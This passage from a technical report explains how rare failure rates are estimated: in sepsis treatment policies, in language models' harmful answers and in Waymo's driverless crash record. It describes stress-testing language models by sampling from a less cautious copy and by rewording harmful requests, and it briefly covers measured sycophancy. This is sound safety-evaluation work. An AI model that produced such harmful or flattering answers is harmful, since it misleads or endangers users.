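That policy always recommends a single action in each state, so a patient's weight drops to zero as soon as the doctor does anything else. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a longer stay gives the doctor more chances to depart from the policy. If doctors agree with the policy 60% of the time at each step, they agree throughout 13% of four-step stays but only 0.13% of 13-step stays.

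Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients. Most of the loss therefore comes from the length of the histories and the variety in doctors' decisions, rather than from unusual recommendations by the new policy.

About 21% of the patients in this dataset died. If 25 typical patients counted equally, the estimated death rate would have a typical relative error of 39%. Those 25 patients would have a 98% chance of including no cases of a complication that affects one patient in 1,000.

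In one comparison, a policy of never giving either treatment appeared to do better than every other policy, including the doctors'. The only patients whose care matched this policy were those whom doctors had left untreated, and they were less ill to begin with.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by evaluating a slightly randomised version of their policy. It takes the recommended action 99% of the time and divides the other 1% among the remaining 24 actions. Other things being equal, one recorded action that differs from the recommendation reduces a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400. Every patient stays in the calculation, but most still have almost no effect on the result.

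They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. This is weak evidence that the recommendations were good, because Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so for almost any policy that recommends low doses, mortality rises with the gap between the actual and recommended dose.

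### Unrecorded causes and unknown probabilities

More records would reduce the random error, but not the error from causes missing from the records. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) defines a hidden confounder as something that influences both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data. In Shao's example, airline ticket prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so if the data don't include holidays, higher prices can appear to increase sales.

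In medicine, the missing cause may be something a doctor notices at the bedside. Suppose 10% of patients show a sign of severe illness that nobody records. Half of these patients die, compared with 5% of the others, whether or not they receive a certain drug. If doctors give the drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the others, 27.5% of treated patients die but only 5.5% of untreated ones. An evaluation based on these records would predict that never using the drug would cut deaths from 9.5% to 5.5%, when it would change nothing. More records would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

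Researchers can also lose relevant information when they simplify the records. Gottesman and colleagues repeatedly sorted the same patients into 100 states, changing only the random starting point of the sorting program. The resulting policies agreed with the first policy on 26% of treatment choices.

Another problem is that hospitals record what a doctor did, but not how likely the doctor was to do it. Researchers have to estimate these probabilities from similar cases, and the errors multiply. If the estimate is 10% too low at each of 13 steps, the patient's importance weight is almost four times too large. Self-normalising cancels an error that is the same for every patient, but not one that varies with the severity of the illness or the length of stay.

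Hidden reasons for actions and unknown action probabilities are less serious problems when the logs come from an older version of a software agent. If the developers store everything the agent observed and the probability of each action, the logs include all the information behind its choices, and evaluators don't have to estimate the probabilities.

### Reassessments from 2025 and 2026

Critics of the AI Clinician also objected that four-hour steps can hide rapid changes in a patient's condition. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) replied to one critique with further details of the work. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 stays from the same database, with about 2,750 of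 them in the test set.

They gave a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death, without discounting in the evaluation, so the estimated value is simply a survival rate in percent. The doctors' rate was 94.1%. Three of the 32 test results show how the estimates varied:

| Effective sample size | Estimated survival under the new policy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.9% | 91.6% to 99.9% |
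| 162 | 94.9% | 92.5% to 96.7% |
| 431 | 94.1% | 92.4% to 95.6% |

The result with the largest effective sample size is almost identical to the doctors' survival rate. When Sun and Tang compared candidate policies, the estimated survival rate approached 100% as the effective sample size shrank. We would expect this if deaths are uncommon, because a few heavily weighted patients will often all be survivors. A developer who picks the policy with the highest estimate may therefore pick one whose evaluation included hardly any deaths.

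To prevent this, Sun and Tang required a minimum effective sample size, but they set the minimum by hand and acknowledge that this could bias the results. They also evaluated a version of each policy that draws its decisions from the doctors' estimated probabilities 10% of the time. Over 13 steps, about three quarters of patients would have at least one decision drawn this way, so the estimate partly reflects the doctors' behaviour.

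As a second check, they trained a network to predict each policy's value. Its confidence intervals were usually less than half a percentage point wide, and several didn't contain the network's own estimate. Intervals this narrow can't include all the uncertainty in the model.

The effective sample size can be much larger if the new policy stays close to current practice. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* describes policies for treating low blood pressure that make recommendations only where doctors treat similar patients differently. These policies had effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. However, the method can't assess a treatment that doctors never use.

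Unrecorded causes remain a problem even in large studies. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, appraise OVISS, a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients that used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. The study projected that following the policy would reduce the odds of death by 19%. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026), the policy started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas doctors started it at 0.37.

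The OVISS data didn't include whether patients had received suitable antibiotics or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. Murray and colleagues point out that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole projected benefit if it raised both the chance of receiving vasopressin and the risk of the outcome by 46%. They conclude that off-policy evaluation is useful for generating hypotheses but can't replace testing a policy on new patients.

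Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* that earlier studies often used methods that can make evaluations inaccurate. Researchers continue to learn treatment policies from records, as Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*.

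### Adding chosen trials to the records

If a limited number of new trials is possible, testers can use them to fill gaps in the records. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, propose a method called CAD for choosing these trials, which they call probes. It starts from the share of time that each policy spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. If a fraction α of the combined data comes from probes, the combined share is

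q(s, a) = (1 − α) × d_old(s, a) + α × d_probe(s, a),

where d_old describes the logs and d_probe the probes. CAD chooses the probe policy that minimises

Σ d_new(s, a)²/q(s, a) = 1 + χ²(d_new‖q),

where d_new describes the new policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence used earlier. The sum is infinite if the new policy visits a combination that the data can never contain.

Probes can't simply start wherever data are missing. They have to begin from an ordinary start and reach each state through the environment's normal transitions. CAD enforces this with a flow constraint:

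time in s = (1 − γ) × share of starts in s + γ × Σ d_probe(s′, a′) × P(s | s′, a′).

The time spent in a state must equal what arrives from ordinary starts and from other states. The program estimates the transition probabilities from the data, runs a batch of probes and updates its plan, usually three times. It then weights the recorded rewards by the visiting frequencies, as in the single-ratio method described earlier.

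Li, Bi and Ding tested CAD on three tasks. In Gridworld, the new policy heads for a goal on a small grid, while the old one mostly wanders around the other side. In LunarLander, the new policy sometimes fires a side engine near the ground, which takes the craft into states that the old policy rarely visited. The third task uses recordings of human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to evaluate a learned driving policy, with the probes run in a simulator. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error):

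| | Gridworld | LunarLander | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged episodes | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Probes | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| True value | 3.0 | about 14 | Not reported |
| Error with logs only | 3.0 | 11.0 | 0.038 |
| Error with partly or fully random probes | 2.9 | 12.7 | 0.031 |
| Error with probes that run the new policy | 0.86 | 8.7 | 0.023 |
| Error with CAD | 0.29 | 5.3 | 0.011 |

More logs from the old policy were a poor substitute for probes. In LunarLander, the error stayed at about 12 when the logs increased from 1,000 to 5,000 episodes. With 200 probes, running the new policy was almost as accurate as CAD in Gridworld and the Waymo task, but CAD was still much more accurate in LunarLander. With 500 Waymo logs and 100 probes, running the new policy was slightly more accurate than CAD. The comparisons omit the simplest alternative, averaging the results of the new policy's trials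 and ignoring the logs.

### What would change for rare failures

CAD estimates average return. The Waymo task comes closest to measuring failures, because the reward is a penalty for leaving the road or hitting something. But with a discount factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, a collision five seconds into a drive counts for only 0.5% of its full penalty. An error of 0.011 would also be more than 1,000 times as large as a failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

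The criterion is best met when the combined data look exactly like the new policy's own, but even then the two-gate agent would need a million episodes for a 10% error. For rare failures, the criterion would have to favour the states and actions that lead to failure, which requires some idea of which those are. If neither the logs nor the probes contain a failure, CAD's estimate of the failure probability is zero.

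In tasks with continuous states, CAD also groups similar states into cells, with 160 cells for LunarLander and 40 for driving. If a cell contains a few dangerous states among many safe ones, the weights can't separate them well. This may hardly affect the estimated average return but could badly distort the estimate of a small failure probability. Li, Bi and Ding leave estimating unusually bad outcomes to future work.

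### Why careful operators leave few useful records

People try to repeat successes and avoid failures, so their records contain many ways to succeed and few ways to fail. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the records contain evidence of poor results with aggressive treatment and almost no evidence of what happens without it.

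Policies can also differ from doctors in the other direction. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* reports that learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors gave these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time. In both cases, the policies and doctors disagree most when the risk is highest.

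Suppose one car trip in 1,000 includes an icy bend. Human drivers always slow down for it and never crash there. A new driving policy drives like the humans except that it doesn't slow down for the bend, and it crashes on one icy bend in ten. If it has no other crashes, its failure probability is 1 in 10,000 per trip, but a weighted estimate from the human records is zero, however many trips they cover.

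As with the safer policy's log in the two-gate example, the effective sample size gives no warning here. In 100,000 trips, about 99,900 have a weight of 1 and the other 100 have a weight of zero. The average weight is more informative. With full coverage it would be 1 apart from random error, but here it is 0.999, and the missing 0.001 is the probability that the new policy does something the records don't cover. In the worst case, all of those trips end in a crash, which gives the bounds

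weighted estimate ≤ p ≤ weighted estimate + (1 − average weight).

For the icy bend, p lies between 0 and 1 in 1,000. More records would make the estimates of these limits more precise but would not narrow the range between them. In long episodes, the weights usually vary too much for anyone to detect such a small shortfall.

If one driver in 1,000 takes icy bends at full speed, the records include the dangerous behaviour, but estimating the risk to within 10% would take about a billion trips. Those drivers may also be unusually skilled or have winter tyres that nobody recorded, which would make the estimate too low.

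To get a single estimate without coverage, the tester has to make assumptions about the missing cases. In *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) assume that the value of each action is a sum of separate effects from a few features of the state. This lets them evaluate a policy from a small number of long records. But suppose human drivers go fast on dry bends and on straight icy roads without crashing. Such a model would add the two harmless effects and predict that driving fast on an icy bend is also safe.

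Targeted trials would replace this assumption with evidence. On a test track with an icy bend, about 900 runs of the new policy would measure its crash rate there with a 10% error, and 100,000 ordinary human trips would measure how often such bends occur equally accurately. Combining the two estimates gives p with an error of about 14%. Probes that satisfy CAD's flow constraint would need about 900,000 trips to encounter 900 icy bends, because no choice of actions makes the ice more common. Starting trials in the dangerous situation is often practical for cars and for language models, which developers can restart from recorded conversations, but for the sickest sepsis patients it would mean deliberately withholding treatment.

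## Sampling experiments on rare harmful outputs of language models

Unlike researchers who rely on hospital records, evaluators of language models can run the model as often as their budget allows, and they know exactly how likely it was to take each action.

### A language model as a policy

As mentioned earlier, each token that a language model writes is an action, and the state is the text so far, including the prompt. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program that runs it draws one at random. As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the probability of a whole answer is the product

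P(answer | prompt) = product of P(next token | prompt and text so far).

The next state is the old text with the new token added, so for a fixed prompt all the randomness comes from the policy. The evaluator can calculate importance weights directly from the token probabilities.

Because the state includes the whole text, two answers never reach the same state again once they differ in one token. With a table of failure probabilities, temporal-difference learning could not share estimates between them after that point. The table would also be too large to store. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* puts the number of ten-token texts that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, can write at about 10⁴⁷.

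### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The on-policy estimate is the share of a model's answers that are harmful when it answers the same prompt many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made this estimate for 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. They used five fairly small open-weight models, all trained to refuse such requests. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, a wording designed to get around that training. A judge, another language model trained to grade answers, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

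| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single answers came from greedy decoding, a deterministic policy that always takes the most probable token. The 10,000 answers came from a different policy, which sampled tokens according to the model's probabilities. A safe greedy answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the sampled answers are safe.

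The last column gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000. A request with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, and if it is, it counts as much as a request that fails half the time. The ranking of the models also depends on the number of answers sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request.

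This test used more than 3 million answers per model, but the estimated failure probability for a request that fails once in 10,000 times still has a typical relative error of 100%.

### Sampling from a less cautious copy

Angell and colleagues make their off-policy estimate by sampling from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then correcting the result with importance weights. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 of the copy's answers were close to those from 10,000 of the original model's answers. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

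The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, because the 10,000 answers used as a reference contain so few of them. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the reference estimate was zero. Among requests with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, this raises the average number of harmful answers per request from 1 to about 1.6. The reference is therefore about 58% too high for these requests, and a perfectly accurate weighted estimate would look too low.

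Angell and colleagues also tested two failures that can follow harmless questions: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). They tested two of the models with 20 leading questions for each failure. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and their advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

### How the weights stay under control

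An answer may contain hundreds of tokens, so the curse of horizon applies here too. Angell and colleagues limit it in two ways. At each token, they mix the original model's probabilities into the copy's:

b(token) = (1 − α) × copy(token) + α × original(token).

Since b is never less than α times the original probability, the ratio of the original probability to b can never exceed 1/α. If α is 0.5, each token can at most double the weight. This limit alone does little to constrain the weight of a 200-token answer, which could in principle reach 2²⁰⁰.

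The other safeguard is to switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes the ratio for every later token exactly 1. With α = 0.5 and a switch after five tokens, no weight can exceed 2⁵, or 32, however long the answer is.

Returning this early still produces many harmful answers if the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered the same request with a refusal that began "I can't provide" and a harmful answer that began "I can provide". Returning this early would help much less with producing harmful answers that start like a refusal and become harmful later.

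With a cap of 32, a bad copy could still make the evaluator need up to 32 times as many answers as plain counting would. The defensive sampling described earlier would lower the cap to 2 by choosing between the two models once per answer instead of mixing them at every token.

Angell and colleagues chose the mixing share and the switching point using 10% of the requests, then used the same settings for all of them. These settings had the lowest error of those they compared, but may work poorly for some requests.

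### Following up promising partial answers

An evaluator can also keep the original model throughout and spend more effort on partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method from molecular simulation:

1. Start many answers at once and give them equal weights that add up to 1.
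2. Pause after a set number of tokens and group the partial answers by how promising they look.
3. In each group, copy some partial answers and drop others until every group has about the same number. Divide the group's total weight equally among those that remain.
4. Let the original model continue all of them, and repeat. At the end, add up the weights of the harmful answers.

Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 answers, each with weight 0.001. At the first pause, 990 look like refusals and 10 look like they might become harmful. The program reduces the refusals to 500 and copies the other 10 until there are 500 of them. This second group still has a total weight of 0.01, so each answer in it now has weight 0.00002. If five of them end up harmful and none of the refusals do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

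Plain counting would find an average of only 0.1 harmful answers in 1,000. The typical error of the split estimate is still about 55%, because all 500 promising answers come from just 10 beginnings and only five of those answers turned out harmful. Matching that error by plain counting would take about 34,000 answers. But if one of the apparent refusals had ended in a harmful answer, it would have added 0.00198 to the estimate, making it about 20 times larger.

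The estimate is right on average no matter how the program forms the groups. Poor grouping only makes it less precise, as with the predictors of dangerous starting conditions. Liu and colleagues group early partial answers by the model's internal activity because these contain too little text for a judge to score reliably. They group later ones by the judge's score.

They first tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. One prompt led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Each estimate used 14,336 stories, and they made 40 estimates with most methods. The table gives the results per million stories:

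| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Estimates of zero | Saving in samples over counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting (calculated) | 12.4 | 29 | 84% | 1 |
| Copy and reweight (Angell and colleagues) | 16.7 | 37 | 11% | 0.6 (calculated) |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score only | 18.6 | 48 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, internal activity and then judge's score | 12.9 | 20 | 3% | 2.2 |

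Even the best version only halved the number of stories needed, and a single estimate was typically off by more than the true probability. Its main advantage was that it rarely estimated zero, whereas counting would do so 84% of the time. The averages are hard to rank because the reference probability comes from only 13 toxic stories among about a million.

The other test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The errors below are for the average of five runs, each with 1,024 answers. The last column gives the typical error we would expect from counting failures in the same total number of answers:

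| Category of request | Harmful share of 10,000 answers | Error: copy and reweight | Error: weighted ensemble | Typical error: counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

The weighted ensemble was more accurate than reweighting in all three categories, but these failures were common enough that counting failures would probably have been about as accurate or better. Liu and colleagues ran both methods themselves on a small selection of prompts, so their results don't overturn the savings that Angell's group found across 313 requests, but they do suggest that the savings vary greatly between requests.

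The weighted ensemble also took less time than the proposal-based methods, with similar hardware use, because it has no proposal to learn. The computing needed to learn a proposal can determine which method is worthwhile. *Iterative Unalignment* trains a separate proposal for each kind of event. In one test, the event was three particular words appearing in a given order in a ten-token text, and 95% of estimates had to be within a factor of ten of the truth. For an event with probability 2.6 in 1,000, the trained proposal needed 96 samples and counting needed 1,156, but with training included, the proposal took about 59 times as much computing. For an event with probability 1.25 in a million, the proposal needed 1,152 samples instead of 2.4 million and reduced total computing by a factor of 35.

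### Multilevel splitting over prompts

Multilevel splitting, mentioned earlier for simulated molecules, is closely related to the weighted ensemble. It sets a series of increasingly severe levels and multiplies the chances of getting from each one to the next:

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level).

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this method to prompts instead of partial answers to estimate how often random prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. For example, suppose the failure is an answer of more than 4,000 tokens. A tester tries 100 prompts, and the ten longest answers exceed 600 tokens. The tester then varies those ten prompts to produce 100 whose answers all exceed 600 tokens, and the ten longest of these answers exceed 1,500. Varying the prompts for those ten gives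 100 whose answers all exceed 1,500 tokens, and 20 of these answers exceed 4,000. The estimated probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002.

The method needs only the model's answers, so Eshra and colleagues could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models. They used as few as 200 prompts. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how often users would see such answers.

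Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to the internal activity that random inputs produce in models with one, two or four layers. They estimate how often a particular token becomes the model's most probable next token, for probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized similarly, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Splitting also loses its usual guarantee of being right on average, because it samples from an approximation of the model's internal activity.

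### Checking estimates that counting cannot reach

For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion. This probability is too small to check by sampling answers and counting the harmful ones. Even for a probability of one in a billion, estimating it this way with a 10% error requires about 100 billion answers.

*Iterative Unalignment* gets around this by choosing events whose probability can be estimated without waiting for them to occur. If the failure is that a certain word appears, the model gives that word a probability at each step, even when it doesn't appear. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears, then averaging the totals over many texts, gives the failure probability. This provided reference values with errors of about 1% for events as rare as one in a billion. For events with probabilities between 1 in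 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the trained proposals reduced computing by a factor of more than 800, including the computing used for training. The shortcut doesn't work when a judge has to assess a whole answer, so these tests support the sampling method but not its use on harmful answers this rare.

A proposal can also miss a kind of failure, as in the simulator tests. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this problem by widening the definition of a toxic story after sampling had finished. On one prompt, the wider definition raised the true rate from 44 to 289 per million. The copy-and-reweight method had been tuned to the narrow definition, and its old samples gave an estimate of 121 per million, 58% too low. Estimates from the weighted ensemble's old samples were off by 1% to 14%, depending on the grouping.

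### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

All these methods estimate how often the judge flags an answer, which may differ greatly from how often the model fails. If the true failure probability is p, the judge catches a share r of failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe answers, then

judged rate = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful (p), and a judge flags 90% of harmful answers (r) and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones (f). The judged rate is then about 1.09 in 1,000, which is about 11 times the true rate, and only one flagged answer in 12 is harmful. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that for rare violations the relative bias is roughly f/p, so false alarms matter far more than missed failures. It adds that wrongly flagged items are usually borderline, so an inflated rate still contains some useful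 information.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction, which solves the equation for p:

p = (judged rate − f)/(r − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates r and f from human-labelled answers and adds a confidence interval. This works well for common failures, but in the example, estimating p to within about 10% requires knowing f to within 1 in 100,000, which would take about 10 million labelled safe answers. Having people read every flagged answer would take far less labelling, since a million answers would produce about 1,090 flags, including 90 of the 100 real failures.

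False alarms can also make an off-policy estimate disagree with counting. Suppose the copy refuses only 10% of the time, while the original almost always refuses. Refusals from the copy then have an average weight of about 10. In 1,000 answers from the copy, there are about 100 refusals, and the same judge usually raises no false alarms on them, so the estimate is typically much lower than the judged rate. About one time in ten, a false alarm raises the estimate to around 1 in 100.

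The results for the five models put some limit on how often the judge wrongly flagged safe answers. If it flagged one safe answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would have at least one answer marked harmful after 10,000 tries, even if the model always refused. For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of requests did. If the false-alarm rate was the same for all requests, it can't have been much above 1 in 50,000 for that model. It could still have been much higher for a few borderline requests.

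A judge that misses most failures creates the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge for agents that carry out transactions for customers caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. With such a judge, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's false alarm rate. A reported rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate unless human labels show how much the judge misses. If the labels show that it catches one failure in five, the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate after n answers with no reported defects rises from 3/n to 15/n.

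### From one prompt to many

Most of these experiments fix the prompt, but users phrase the same request in many ways. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each of 309 of their requests 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. One request had an estimated risk of 5 in a trillion, while its riskiest rewording had an estimated risk of 1.5 in 1,000.

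The highest of 25 noisy estimates can be high by chance, so the researchers checked the riskiest wordings by ordinary sampling. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The estimates had therefore identified wordings that were more dangerous.

They then used the risks of 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the rest. If F(t) is the share of tested prompts with a risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

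1 − F(t)ⁿ.

The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups, so the experiment did not test the predictions on new requests. The formula also assigns zero probability to a prompt being riskier than the worst one tested.

To predict beyond the worst observed prompt, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the ten riskiest. Let Q(n) be the risk that one prompt in n exceeds. They assume that for large n

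−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

and fit C and k to those ten prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 1 in 1,000. The logarithm shrinks by a quarter for each tenfold increase in n, so the formula predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a risk above 0.56% and one in 100,000 has a risk above 2.1%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for information about dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. In most of these tests, "risk" meant the probability that the model would produce one particular text or keyword, which is quick to compute but leaves out other harmful answers. A smaller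 test used sampled answers, though it still identified harmful ones by keyword, and its forecasts were closer to the truth.

The same forecasts can estimate the chance of at least one failure across a whole set of prompts. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is especially risky. For example, a million prompts that each fail once in a million times have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. But ten prompts are too few to support a forecast well, and the extrapolation assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, and that users may start using it in new ways.

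## Failure rates measured in deployment

Every trip or conversation with a deployed agent is an on-policy episode under ordinary conditions, so evaluators don't have to guess what the agent will face. Counting failures gives a fair estimate of the failure rate, as long as someone notices them and the agent doesn't change during the count. US companies must report driverless taxi crashes to the government, so few serious failures should go unnoticed, but the taxis' software changes often.

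### Crashes per mile

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The counts below follow from its published reductions:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Typical relative error of Waymo's count |
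|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 7% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 11% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 58% |

The estimate for injury crashes is as accurate as a tester could reasonably want. For serious crashes, three events are enough to show that Waymo's rate is far below the human one, but the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo reported a 92% reduction at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million. We would expect this rise if the count had stayed at three while the miles increased.

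Other studies of the same fleet also found fewer crashes or insurance claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed comparison at 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A later comparison, at 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

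*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the newest independent analysis and comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

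The human crash rate is often harder to estimate than Waymo's. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. The IIHS figure covers a wider area that includes Oakland. This disagreement affects how much safer the cars look than human drivers, but not the estimate of the cars' own crash rate.

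The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. A low injury rate therefore partly reflects how the company uses its cars, not only how well they drive.

### Fatal crashes

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of no fatal crashes over 50 million miles.

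At the same human rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo says it doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its three crashes with serious injuries or deaths include any fatal ones, apart from cases for which it is still waiting for a police report. If none of the three was fatal, the record would be strong evidence of a lower death rate, since a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance only 0.25% of the time. If all three were fatal, the evidence would be much weaker, since such a fleet would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

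Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes more driving. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculates that showing an average of 100 million miles between fatal crashes takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which matches the 3/n rule.

### Miles driven by successive versions

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by several versions of its policy, because the company keeps changing its software and hardware. For the version now on the road, most of the record is off-policy data from older versions. Nobody reweights these miles, so the overall crash rate is an average across all the versions, weighted by the distance each one drove.

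Waymo acknowledges this and gives two reasons for pooling the miles. Splitting them would leave too few crashes in each part, and recent versions already account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown quickly. The total stood at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so 37% of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Waymo uses other tests to decide whether new software is ready for release, and treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

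Dividing the IIHS figures further, by year, reveals little. Waymo had 16 crashes in 9.1 million miles in 2023 and 47 in 40 million miles in 2024, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. The drop could easily be due to chance. The mix of cities also changed, with Phoenix's share of the miles falling from 71% to 52%.

A pooled rate can also hide a bad release. If new software doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.35 per million miles, it would have about 13 injury crashes in its first 10 million miles instead of 7, which should at least raise suspicion. But the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70. If the release instead made serious crashes ten times as common, there would still be a 33% chance of seeing none in those 10 million miles.

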